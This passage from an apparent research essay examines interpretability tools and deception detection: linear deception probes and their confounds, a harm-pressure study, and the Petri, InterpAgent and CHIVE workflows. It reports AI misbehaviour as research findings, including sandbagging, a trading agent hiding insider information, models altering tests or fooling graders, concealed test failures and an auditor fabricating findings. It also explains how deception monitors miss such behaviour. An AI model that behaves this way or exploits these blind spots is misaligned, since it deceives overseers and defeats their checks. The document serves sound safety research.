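$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(w\cdot h_i + b\right).$$

Here $h_i$ is the list of activations at token $i$, and $w$ and $b$ are the values the probe learned. A higher $s$ means the answer looks more deceptive.

The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random deceptive answer above a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The probe scored above 0.96 on tests such as insider trading and sandbagging. In the insider trading test, a model acting as a trading bot can hide from its manager that it used a secret tip. In sandbagging, a model deliberately does badly on an evaluation. The probe was trained only on simple facts, so it generalised surprisingly well.

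Using a probe as an alarm also requires a threshold for its score $s$. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught 96% of deceptive answers in role-play scenarios, with false alarms on 1% of ordinary answers. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the released code had set the threshold from individual tokens instead of whole answers. With that corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers.

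The results became less consistent when researchers tried other kinds of dishonesty. Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model, and got an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten datasets. The probe scored almost perfectly (0.984) when a prompt had explicitly told the model to lie. On MASK questions in which pressure leads a model to contradict facts it otherwise states correctly, it scored 0.374, so it tended to give honest answers higher deception scores.

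Probes trained on a dataset's own examples scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Honest and dishonest answers therefore look different inside the model, but the difference varies between datasets, and some of it may come from quirks in how people built each one. Training on instructions about lying under pressure raised the MASK score from 0.374 to 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that an organisation should decide which kind of deception worries it and choose a probe to match. If an operator asks only for a study of deception, the agent has to make that decision, and existing probes are best at detecting lying on instruction.

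Von Klinski and colleagues show that a deception probe's score can depend heavily on whether the true and false answers follow the same prompt. They collected true answers from models in their usual assistant role and false answers from the same models playing characters such as flat-earthers and medieval physicians. On Llama 3.3 70B, one of the Goldowsky-Dill probes separated the two with an AUROC of 0.862. But a probe could do this by recognising the prompt, without any information about whether the answer is true. When the researchers placed both kinds of answer after the same character prompt, the score fell to 0.438, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

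Another of their tests suggests that the probe had instead learned to detect whether an answer follows instructions. The prompt asks for 7 + 6 and tells the model to put the answer in square brackets. The researchers compare "(13)", which is right but ignores the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The probe scored 0.170 on questions like this, so it usually treated the wrong answer in the requested format as the truthful one. Nearly all the earlier probes did worse than chance on this test.

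Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on examples that included instructions to give wrong answers, so that a model had to answer falsely to obey. The probe scored 0.976 when true and false answers shared a character prompt. Careful controls can greatly improve a probe, but the researchers designed this one to avoid the particular confusions they tested for, and they expect that others remain.

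Lies that models are trained to tell have been harder to catch than lies they are prompted to tell. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Their version of the Goldowsky-Dill probe scored 0.85 on prompted lies but 0.52 on models they had trained to hide something, where guessing gives 0.5. Its AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still detected some signal but its threshold no longer suited these models. A language model that read the target's written reasoning did better, at 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only training examples whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

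Some evidence points the other way. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained only on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with a perfect average score, and that probes transferred between role-play and a bluffing game. Cooney and colleagues also found, across 31 models, that detectors generally worked better on more capable ones. But prompts elicited all of these lies, so the common signal might be a response to being told to deceive. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) tests probes across both kinds of deception and also finds that detecting deception and controlling it can each succeed without the other.

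### A tractable substitute: harm pressure

Researchers can avoid the labelling problem by studying a narrower behaviour that meets all five requirements. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) include an example that the researchers chose for its simplicity. A model that normally answers a multiple-choice question correctly may choose a wrong answer if the user first states a harmful purpose. The stated purpose is the trigger, the same question without it is the control, and an answer key provides the check.

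The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each. It answered all of them correctly without the harmful statement and 48.1% correctly with it. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model was not reliably choosing the wrong answer, which would have put its score near 0%.

They then tested three explanations:

- The statement might have changed which answer the model took to be true. This was mostly not the case, because a feature for correct answers was still more active on the right option in all but 7% of cases.
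- The attention heads that select an answer might have picked the right one, with a later step reversing the choice. The researchers ruled this out, because the heads themselves often attended to the wrong option.
- Refusal might have interfered with those heads. The evidence supported this explanation. One feature, normally active when the model declines a harmful request and offers an alternative, combined with features that detect harm to reduce attention to the correct answer. When the researchers suppressed that single feature, accuracy rose to 93%.

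A deception probe cannot give this kind of causal explanation, which shows that a model can represent the right answer without using it and identifies much of the reason. The researchers found similar interactions when users described medical symptoms or asked for a fake invoice, so the mechanism may also contribute to other kinds of withholding. The base model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, answered every question correctly despite the harmful statements. The researchers do not yet know whether that later training created the mechanism or gave an existing one a new use.

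Anthropic had asked whether Claude reasoned in several steps about how to withhold the answer. The behavior the study found looks more like a habit of refusing, in a format that leaves little room to refuse, and does not show that Claude was deceiving anyone. Smith and colleagues saw something similar in Gemma 3 27B on a related test that demanded a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then told the user it had done so deliberately, which would undo any deception.

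We can learn even less from the study about deception in open-ended work. A coding agent hiding a failed test has to decide when to mislead, keep its story consistent over many steps and respond to a reader who becomes suspicious. Most of this has no known correct answer and no pair of options for an attention head to select between. The results also come from one older model, and the team presented them as preliminary.

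### Are stand-ins worth studying?

The best argument for a stand-in like harm pressure is that it makes experiments possible. The Anthropic researchers could reject two explanations because they could produce the behaviour on demand and knew the right answers. With naturally arising deception, they would have had fewer examples and persistent disagreement about the labels. Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted proxy tasks for the same reason.

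Even Smith and colleagues, who doubt most existing deception datasets, see value in studying easier targets. Current models sometimes alter a software test so that bad code passes, or learn to sound convincing to the model that grades them. These behaviours may be reflexes, but they do harm, and researchers can define them well enough to test whether a detector works. Researchers might make progress on them well before anyone has a clear case of strategic deception to study.

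How good a stand-in has to be depends on its use. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that a detector can be useful as one auditing tool among many, even if it responds to misbehaviour in general. The strong hope is that it could support claims such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a certain goal". They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one well beyond current methods. Results from stand-ins can therefore help with auditing long before they justify claims about what a model believes.

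The main argument against stand-ins, made by Smith and colleagues, is that nobody can yet check whether the results carry over, because there are no agreed examples of strategic deception to test them on. They don't predict that the results will fail to carry over, but they see reason for doubt, because simple kinds of deception may each have their own mechanism while complex deception may have no single mechanism. A chess program can often play a certain type of attack without any component dedicated to it, because the attack emerges from a general search. If deception can emerge from general planning in the same way, an agent could explain harm pressure perfectly and learn nothing about how to find deception.

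A stand-in can also hide the streetlight effect. An agent might report that it studied deception when its dataset contained role-play and its probe measured obedience. The topic would look important and the experiments might all be sound, but the coverage table would wrongly list deception as studied.

Stand-ins still seem worth an agent's time if the operator records what the agent measured. The harm-pressure study belongs in a row called "gives wrong answers when the user states a harmful purpose", and the row for deception stays open. Before a run, the operator can ask the agent which of the five requirements the real target fails and how the stand-in gets around the problem. The operator should also reserve part of the budget for a second stand-in with a different trigger, such as an incentive to lie rather than an instruction to lie. A finding that disappears without the instruction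 was probably about following instructions.

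## Where an agent's workflow decides what gets studied

By the time an agent starts explaining a behaviour, earlier steps in its workflow have usually rejected most of the alternatives. An operator can therefore have a full record of what the agent measured without knowing why it studied that behaviour rather than another. To understand the choice of target, a reader needs to know who supplied the candidates, what ranked them, and which ones the workflow discarded.

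### When a person names the component

In one of the earliest automated systems, from 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model label neurons by reading texts that activate each one and writing a description. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando call such labels "one-shot" because no experiments follow. In Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's tests, a one-shot label from a small model cost about a fiftieth of a cent, so labelling a million features would cost about $200. At that price, researchers can label every feature, but they still have to choose which labels to read.

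FIND, the benchmark behind MIT's synthetic neurons, replaced the single step with experiments, but researchers still chose each neuron. MAIA, a 2024 agent for models that process images, generates and edits pictures to see what makes a neuron respond, but a person typically chooses the neuron. Haklay and colleagues also chose what their agent would study in 2026, when they gave it a finished circuit. If one of these agents explains something trivial, it is because a person asked it to.

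Newer systems, such as InterpAgent, Petri and CHIVE, choose more of what to study themselves. A finding from one of them may depend on a default setting or threshold that no user thought about.

### InterpAgent: from a topic to a feature

InterpAgent finds features by comparing groups of prompts, such as Spanish prompts and prompts in other languages, so whoever prepares the groups makes the first choice about what gets studied. Users can supply files of prompts on any subject, but the only ready-made concepts listed in the system's instructions are nine languages. Studying any other subject requires users to write or find the prompts themselves.

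The search looks for differences between these groups, so it cannot find what they have in common. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ran it on a small model of Python code in which earlier researchers had manually identified four neurons that help to close quotation marks. The search found two of them. It missed a third, which responds to single and double quotation marks alike, because the prompts contrasted single with double. The fourth acts on a quantity that the search did not measure. Similarly, a search that contrasted lies about history with lies about science would miss a general feature for lying.

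For each feature, the system ranks the activations from all the prompts and tests whether the Spanish ones rank higher than chance would explain. This gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the feature did not distinguish the groups. Across thousands of tests, some irrelevant features will pass by chance, about 16 out of 16,000 at a threshold of 0.001.

InterpAgent therefore uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the features that pass. The procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

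$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q.$$

It then keeps the first $k$ features. With $q = 0.001$, at most about one in a thousand of the kept features should be a false alarm. The procedure does not similarly limit how many real features it misses.

A feature must also show a large enough difference. The system measures this partly with Cohen's $d$, the difference between the average activations inside and outside the group, divided by their typical spread:

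$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{in}} - \bar a_{\text{out}}}{s}.$$

The system drops features with a $d$ of 0.3 or less. This removes differences that are real but too small to matter, but it can also remove features that are rarely active. For example, a feature might have an activation of 1 on 2% of the harmful prompts and 0 on everything else. With two groups of equal size, its $d$ is about 0.2, so the system discards it, even if those few prompts are the most dangerous ones.

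A language model then judges whether each remaining candidate is specific and relevant to the topic. In the language benchmark, the statistics produced 8,353 candidates across five language families, and the judge kept 69, ranging from 0.2% of candidates for Semitic languages to 4.0% for Germanic ones. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando deliberately made the first search permissive and relied on the judge to filter the results.

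Before it explains a feature, the system checks again that the feature relates to one of the requested topics, and stops if it doesn't. This makes sense when a user has asked about Spanish, but it also means the system is designed to drop anything unexpected that the search finds. From the features that remain, the agent is instructed to take the one with the largest effect unless the user names another.

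#### What happened to harmful content

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also searched for features related to harmful prompts, Python code and mathematical notation at layers 0, 8 and 11 of Gemma 2 2B, a small model with 26 layers. At layer 0, three features for code and three for mathematics survived, but none for harmful content. One harmful-content feature survived at layer 8 and three at layer 11.

InterpAgent searches layer 0 by default, and the language-family search used only that layer. The default works well for Spanish, but it would have found nothing in this search for harmful content, which matters more for safety. A reader could then have concluded that the model had no such features. The researchers had expected a pattern of this kind, because early layers tend to respond to the surface of a text and later ones to more abstract properties.

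The system can study dangerous subjects when a user sets up the search for it. In one demonstration, the user asked for a feature related to explosives, and the search compared safety-sensitive prompts with matched harmless ones. Pushing the model's activations strongly against the direction the search found made the model less likely to refuse a dangerous request. It still answered harmless questions normally and refused an unrelated illicit request. This result is stronger evidence about the model's behavior than the four features in the wider search, because a feature that is active on harmful prompts may only reflect their topic.

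### Petri: from a scenario to a score

Petri is an auditing tool that uses only black-box methods to look for bad behaviour in conversations. Anthropic released it in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, the company transferred development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds AI evaluations (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Version 3 came out at the same time.

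An audit starts from a seed instruction, a one-paragraph description of a scenario. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool comes with more than 170 seed instructions, including one about flattering a user in a manic episode. A language model called the auditor then invents the user, writes the target model's instructions, conducts a conversation of up to 30 turns and makes up the results of any tools the target uses. If the target resists, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 38 dimensions, such as whether the target did something concerning and whether it noticed the test.

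#### Who writes the scenarios

People supply the built-in candidates. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes how the developers brainstorm from real incidents, other safety research and conversations with colleagues, and include behaviours that may matter only for more capable models. They then write rough seeds and filter out those that seem redundant, unclear or "unlikely to produce informative signal".

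One of their suggestions is to try drafts on an older model, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehaves more readily. This quickly shows whether a scenario can elicit misbehaviour at all. It could also favour the kinds of misbehaviour older models were capable of. A developer who drops every seed that gets no reaction from an old model may lose seeds that depend on abilities the old model lacked.

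The mix of seeds affects the scores too. Anthropic warns that the absolute values depend on how many seeds could plausibly bring out each behaviour, a number it calls "largely arbitrary". Suppose a model misbehaves half the time when given the chance. If 20 seeds offer a chance to flatter and two offer a chance to collude with another model, the audit will produce about ten cases of flattery and one of collusion, even though the model is equally prone to both. Anthropic recommends using the scores to compare models on the same seeds, which avoids this problem.

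#### What rises to the top

Users can sort the finished transcripts by any score. Most scores measure a named behaviour, but some are broader. In its documentation for an earlier version, safety-research, the project's original home, lists a score for anything that "warrants attention for any reason". A broad score gives a strange transcript some chance of reaching a human reader even if nobody had named the behaviour in it, but the scenario must first produce that behaviour.

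A high score may also come from several attempts. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* explains that the judge reads every branch of the conversation, including those the auditor abandoned. A reader therefore needs to know how many branches there were to judge how readily the model misbehaved.

Averages can hide concerning behaviour that appears in only one run. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* explains that when a user runs a scenario several times, Petri reports the mean score by default. A model that scores 10 for concerning behaviour once and 1 on four other runs gets a mean of 2.8, which would probably not attract much attention. Users can ask for the maximum instead.

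The cause of a low score is harder to trace. Petri 2.0 made its tests more realistic by placing the opportunities for misconduct later in the conversation and surrounding them with ordinary content. Several models then took less drastic action on their own initiative. In the transcripts, some models had missed or ignored the opportunity, which likely explains the change. We can't learn from such a transcript what the model would do if it noticed the opportunity.

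Some low scores come from failed audits, such as those where the auditor got stuck in a loop. Meridian Labs advises users to check for this first and to drop or rerun the affected conversations. Rerunning seems safer for coverage, because if complicated scenarios fail more often than simple ones, dropping failures will gradually remove them from the results.

Training an auditor to raise the concern score can also distort its findings. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) rewarded an auditor with a similar score derived from Petri, and it learned to manufacture alarming findings. Their later method kept false accusations rare by having a judge compare pairs of investigations and by including targets with nothing to find. Ordinary Petri users don't train the auditor, but repeatedly adjusting its instructions to get higher scores could cause the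 same problem more slowly.

Version 3 of Petri lets users change more of the setup. An add-on called Dish runs the target inside a real product's software, with its real system prompt and tools, and a companion tool called Bloom tests a single chosen behaviour in depth. The candidates still come from the same place, because someone has to write the seed or choose the behaviour. Users who find a gap in the built-in library can fill it with their own seeds and scoring dimensions.

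### CHIVE: from ordinary conversations to an explanation

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to find unexpected behaviour in ordinary use and work out what in the prompt caused it. CHIVE starts without a list of behaviours to look for.

In one investigation, CHIVE's agent examined how Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, explained a short piece of code. The code contained a function with two inputs named "max" and "min". Gemma usually gave the function's output range as 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. The agent concluded that the names had misled Gemma into treating "max" as the largest possible result.

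The process has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The target model answers each prompt 30 times. Most prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screen.** A language model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and rates how unexpected the behaviour is from 1 to 5. Behaviours that score at least 3 go forward.
3. **Investigate.** An agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 experiments and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
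4. **Verify.** A judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation, and weakly supported investigations drop out.

#### What the screening leaves out

Because the search uses real conversations, it doesn't depend on a list of known risks, but the data still limits what it can find. The researchers dropped very short prompts, because these tend to produce simple, generic behaviour, and very long ones, to save money. In the standard runs they also stopped each response after 500 tokens, less than a page of text. Data like this would not show an agent gradually misleading its user over hours of work.

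The screener's standard for "unexpected" behaviour came largely from the researchers. Karvonen and colleagues found that written criteria alone produced uninteresting behaviours with too little variety. Over many rounds of reading the results by hand, they built a pool of 185 examples, five of which the screener sees each time. This stage needed more manual work than any other. The examples made the search more useful, but they also made its selections depend partly on the researchers' taste.

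A behaviour must also appear in at least 30% of the responses, because the researchers cannot measure a rarer one reliably with 30 samples. If a model threatened the user in 1% of its responses to some prompt, the chance of seeing even one threat in 30 responses would be only 26%, and the screener would reject the behaviour even then. Karvonen and colleagues want to include rarer behaviours in future, which would require more responses per prompt.

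Harm is not a factor in the ranking. Karvonen and colleagues describe most of the behaviours they found as fairly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories. One published investigation, however, concerns a model that helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review, apparently because it had been instructed to be "direct, honest, and bold". They note that a user could redirect the screening towards any class of behaviour, including sycophancy and awareness of being tested.

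#### What the quality filters leave out

The researchers then turned the experiments into a test. Each item is a claim that a specific edit would change how often a behaviour occurs, and the measured result provides the answer. They applied three more filters to these claims, each using a language model:

- **Coherent mechanism.** A judge rates how concrete the explanation is from 1 to 4, and claims below 3 drop out. The researchers wanted causes that a reader could reasonably be expected to predict. If small changes to a prompt turn a character called Sarah into one called Anna, there may be no cause that anybody could put into words.
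- **Reproducibility.** Another agent repeats the experiment from a short description, such as "change the athlete to a musician". About 90% of claims pass. The filter removes effects that depend on the precise wording of an edit.
- **Confounds.** The filter removes edits that changed several things at once, since nobody could tell which change mattered. About 90% pass here too.

For Gemma, 1,408 investigations yielded 4,433 claims, of which 1,294 were kept. The first filter removed most of the rest, although some were dropped only to balance the number of true and false claims. More capable target models produced fewer behaviours with a concrete cause, so the filtered test covers them less well. Qwen3.5-397B, the largest model, ended up with the fewest claims from WildChat.

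All three filters make sense for a test with dependable answers, but if used to choose what to study, they would favour behaviours with a single, easily stated cause. Suppose a coding agent hides a failed test if its instructions mention either a strict deadline or a threat to replace the agent, and one prompt mentions both. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so each looks irrelevant. Removing both stops the behaviour, but that experiment changes two things, so it would probably fail the third filter.

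The behaviours in the discarded claims were still partly predictable, even when their explanations were vague. On claims about Qwen3-8B, a small model, that fell below the mechanism threshold, Claude Opus 4.8 predicted the outcomes with an AUROC of 0.822, and a version of Qwen3-8B trained on CHIVE's results reached 0.848. Karvonen and colleagues also released the unfiltered claims, so other researchers can examine what the filters removed.

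### Why three white-box tools did not help

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test whether white-box tools improve an agent's understanding of a model. An agent read a transcript and estimated the probability that a given edit would change the behaviour. It then did the same with access to one of three tools that read the target's activations. The tools were a sparse autoencoder; Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into sentences; and an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations.

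None of them helped. The AUROC scores for predictions about Gemma were:

| Predicting model | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

The result did not change with more tool calls, different instructions, a second target model or the quality filters removed. The agents did use the tools' output. In one case, Gemma looked up a Twitch channel, "xqc", that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting of a different tool. The natural language autoencoder produced descriptions about famous streamers, so the predicting agent decided that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference. Without the autoencoder, the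 agent had leaned towards the right answer, because it noticed that the name appeared nowhere else in the prompt.

The outputs nearly always mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The natural language autoencoder stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases where an edit changed Gemma's behaviour.

The choice of behaviours limits what we can conclude from the result. The researchers tested only behaviours caused by something in the prompt that they could edit, and a careful reader of the transcript can see the whole prompt. The tools might add more where the cause is invisible, such as an unspoken suspicion that the conversation is a test. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated behaviours, such as writing code to fool a grader, may also have clearer representations inside a model. They still find the failure on simple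 cases discouraging, and advise treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive. That seems right, since nobody has shown that the tools do better on the harder cases where checking is impossible.

The test also gave every agent a preselected behaviour, so it could not measure whether white-box tools help an agent decide what to study. Karvonen and colleagues think the tools may be useful for scanning large numbers of transcripts for unusual readings. An operator could test this by giving two agents the same transcripts, but only one agent the tools, and comparing the behaviours they flag.

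### Tracing a finding to its source

The easiest way to find where a workflow decided what got studied is to work backwards from the report, recording how many candidates entered each step, how many were left, and who set the rule for choosing them. Researchers can then change the earliest rule that looks doubtful and run the workflow again. This might mean searching layer 11 as well as layer 0 with InterpAgent, or screening for harm as well as surprise with CHIVE. If the new run finds something important, the first report was misleading about the model, even though it was accurate about its target.

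Reading a random sample of the discarded candidates takes fewer resources than a new run, but a small sample can miss many wrong rejections. InterpAgent's judge rejected 8,284 candidates in the language benchmark. If a person read 100 of them at random and agreed with every rejection, the true error rate could still be as high as 3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). That would be about 250 wrongly rejected candidates, more than three times as many as the judge kept. For a target such as deception, where one missed feature could matter a great deal, reading the highest-scoring rejected candidates would be better than relying on a random sample alone.

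| Selection point | Example | Bias it can introduce | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made topics and scenarios | InterpAgent's nine languages; Petri's seeds | Favours targets that someone has already thought of and prepared | Which serious harms have no topic or seed |
| Source of prompts | CHIVE's chatbot conversations | Favours everyday requests and short exchanges | Whether another source produces different behaviours |
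| Contrast between groups | InterpAgent's single and double quotation marks | Misses anything the groups share | Whether one group lacks the behaviour entirely |
| Default location | InterpAgent's layer 0 | Favours surface properties of text | Results from middle and later layers |
| Frequency and effect-size thresholds | CHIVE's 30% rule; InterpAgent's minimum $d$ | Removes rare behaviours, however harmful | Results with more samples and a lower threshold |
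| Ranking score | Effect size, concern or unexpectedness | Favours clean, alarming or surprising results over important ones | Whether the order changes when people rate severity |
| Relevance judge | InterpAgent's topic check | Removes discoveries that nobody asked for | The rejected candidates |
| Quality filters | CHIVE's mechanism and confound filters | Favours behaviours with one clear cause | Results with and without the filters |
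| Retries and averages | Petri's branches and mean scores | Retries can exaggerate a behaviour, and averages can hide a rare one | The number of branches, and the maximum beside the mean |

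## What lists of features leave out

InterpAgent takes its candidates from the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and its thresholds and judges can only remove candidates. It therefore never considers a concept that has no SAE feature. If the SAE never learned a feature for hiding mistakes, an agent could search every layer, read every label and wrongly conclude that the model has no representation of hiding its mistakes.

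### Why common concepts get features first

An SAE rebuilds a model's activations, written as a list of numbers $x$, by adding up features:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction that represents feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active the feature is (zero for most features on any given token), and $b$ is a constant. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet by minimising

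$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|\right].$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises feature activity, so that only a few are active at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_x$ means that both terms are averaged over the training text.

Training an SAE to minimize average loss puts rare concepts at a disadvantage. If a concept appears on a share $p$ of tokens, and giving it a feature would lower the loss by $\Delta$ on each of them, the average loss would fall by $p\Delta$. An SAE has a limited number of features, so training tends to use them where $p\Delta$ is largest, regardless of how much harm a concept could do.

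Templeton and colleagues tested which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had a feature, using 100 to 200 single-word concepts of each kind. They gave the model a short prompt that ended with the concept, took the five most active features on the last token and had Claude describe what each responded to. A person then judged whether any of the descriptions was specific to the concept. Concepts that were common in the training text nearly always had a feature, and rare ones usually did not.

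The switch came at a predictable point. A concept had an even chance of its own feature when its frequency was slightly below

$$p \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{alive}}},$$

where $N_{\text{alive}}$ is the number of features that are ever active. The rest are "dead", which the researchers defined as inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens. The three SAEs had about 1, 4 and 34 million features, of which 2%, 35% and 65% were dead. That leaves roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live features, so an eightfold increase in size from the second SAE to the third bought only about a fourfold increase in reach.

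In a made-up example, Spanish cooking comes up once in 100,000 tokens and concealing a failed software test comes up once in 100 million. The largest SAE has an even chance of having a feature for a concept that comes up about once in 12 million tokens. Spanish cooking is over a hundred times more common than that, so it almost certainly has a feature. Concealing a failed test is about eight times too rare for an even chance, which would require an SAE with about 100 million live features, or nearly 290 million in total if 65% were dead again. To reduce the total loss as much as the cooking feature, a feature for the concealed test would have to help 1,000 times as much each time the concept appeared.

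Even if the SAE did learn this feature, there is a 90% chance that it would never activate in a sample of 10 million tokens and would be counted as dead. Most dead features are probably training failures, but a tool that deletes them all could also delete a few of the rarest working features.

#### How far to trust the rule

The evidence for the rule comes from words that are relatively easy to count, though even counting these was not always straightforward, since a search for the element "lead" also finds the verb. The SAEs' training text also closely resembled the model's, so the experiment could not show whether frequency in the SAEs' text or in the model's matters.

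In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove that, under certain assumptions, larger SAEs recover more of the concepts in a text collection, starting with the most common. They then trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in every larger one, and common features were more likely to have such matches. These results support the prediction that more common concepts get features first, but not the exact threshold, and neither model was a chatbot.

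They also found that a general feature can disappear and then return as SAEs get larger. A feature for words beginning with "a" was replaced by narrower ones for "ab" and "ap" in medium-sized SAEs, then reappeared in the largest. Allowing the smaller SAEs more active features removed the effect. By analogy, an SAE might have features for several kinds of lie but none for lying in general, so an agent looking for one general feature could miss the narrower ones.

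A model can have a concept even when the list of features has no entry for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. Features can also combine to represent a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and one for New York State would together identify New York City.

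The researchers found features for lying, deception and the pursuit of power, but they warn against reading much into this, because knowing about lies is different from telling them. People write about deception constantly, but the ordinary text researchers usually use to train SAEs hardly ever includes a model's own decision to mislead its user. An agent that searches labels for "deception" will therefore tend to find features for deception as a subject, and may mistake them for evidence that the model is deciding to mislead its user.

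The borough test is quick enough to run before any search. The operator lists about twenty concepts that matter, writes prompts containing them and counts how many have their own feature. If the SAE has features for only five of the twenty, the operator can conclude much less from a search that finds no feature.

### The activity that SAEs fail to reconstruct

Templeton and colleagues' SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the model's activations, which leaves up to 35% unexplained. Some researchers call this remainder dark matter. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether it consists of features that a larger SAE would learn or of something else.

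They studied SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and tried to predict each activation's error, $x-\hat{x}$, from $x$ with a linear formula. About half of the error was predictable, although the figure ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs. The predictable part shrank as SAEs grew, as expected if it contains features that the smaller ones had no room for. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size as the number of features grew, as long as the number active at once did not change.

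Engels and colleagues then trained new SAEs on each part separately. The one trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of the variation unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its features were slightly harder to describe. The differences are small but fit the idea that the unpredictable part contains fewer ordinary features for an SAE to learn. That part isn't just noise, because both parts affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

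If some activity never breaks down into a few active features, larger SAEs will not capture it. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg are more hopeful about larger SAEs, but their theory assumes that every activation is a sum of a few features. The two studies also used different kinds of model, so the disagreement is unresolved.

An agent can use the error without settling this. It can measure the error on the tokens where a behaviour occurs and compare it with the error elsewhere. If the error is unusually large on those tokens, the active features describe the behaviour poorly, and a bigger SAE of the same kind probably won't help much, because larger SAEs mostly did badly on the same passages as smaller ones.

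### Training an SAE on a narrower subject

A concept that is rare in general text may be common in text about one subject. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) uses this to build specialised SAEs. The method takes a small set of seed texts, searches a large collection for passages with a similar meaning, and continues training an ordinary SAE on those passages. For physics, a search based on 9,200 tokens of seed text produced 13.9 million tokens of training text. The resulting SAE had features related to more of the rare physics terms than an SAE trained further on general text.

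Within the narrower subject, average loss still favours the more common concepts. The researchers therefore also tried a "tilted" loss, which gives more weight to the texts an SAE reconstructs worst:

$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right).$$

$L_i$ is the loss on text $i$, $N$ is the number of texts, and $t$ controls the tilt. The formula gives the ordinary average near $t=0$ and approaches the largest single loss as $t$ grows. Suppose 99 texts have a loss of 1 and one odd text has a loss of 5. The average is 1.04, so the odd text hardly matters. With $t=1$, the tilted loss is 1.43, and the odd text has 36% of the influence on the next training step. With $t=10$, the tilted loss is 4.54, and the odd text has nearly all the influence.

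The tilted loss captures more rare concepts than the ordinary loss, but its features are broader and give researchers less precise control when switched off or amplified. It would therefore suit an agent screening for possible problems, while the ordinary loss would be better for testing whether one feature causes a behaviour.

The clearest practical result used the ordinary loss. A classifier was trained to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. Removing gender features from a general SAE raised the classifier's accuracy on its worst group, such as male nurses, from 24.4% to 76.0%. Doing the same with specialised SAEs, built from five example biographies, raised it to 88.5%. Retraining the classifier afterwards nearly closed the gap, giving 89.0% with the general SAE and 89.5% with the specialised ones.

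Muhamed and colleagues suggest applying the method to deception in future, but they tested it on physics, toxic text, biographies and children's stories, all with small models. They also stress that the quality of a specialised SAE is limited by its seed data. An operator who seeds one with stories about con artists will get a more detailed list of features for such stories, not necessarily for deception by the model itself. The method can help investigate a suspicion that someone already has and can illustrate with examples, but it can't help find behaviour that nobody has thought of.

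### Known targets and unknown ones

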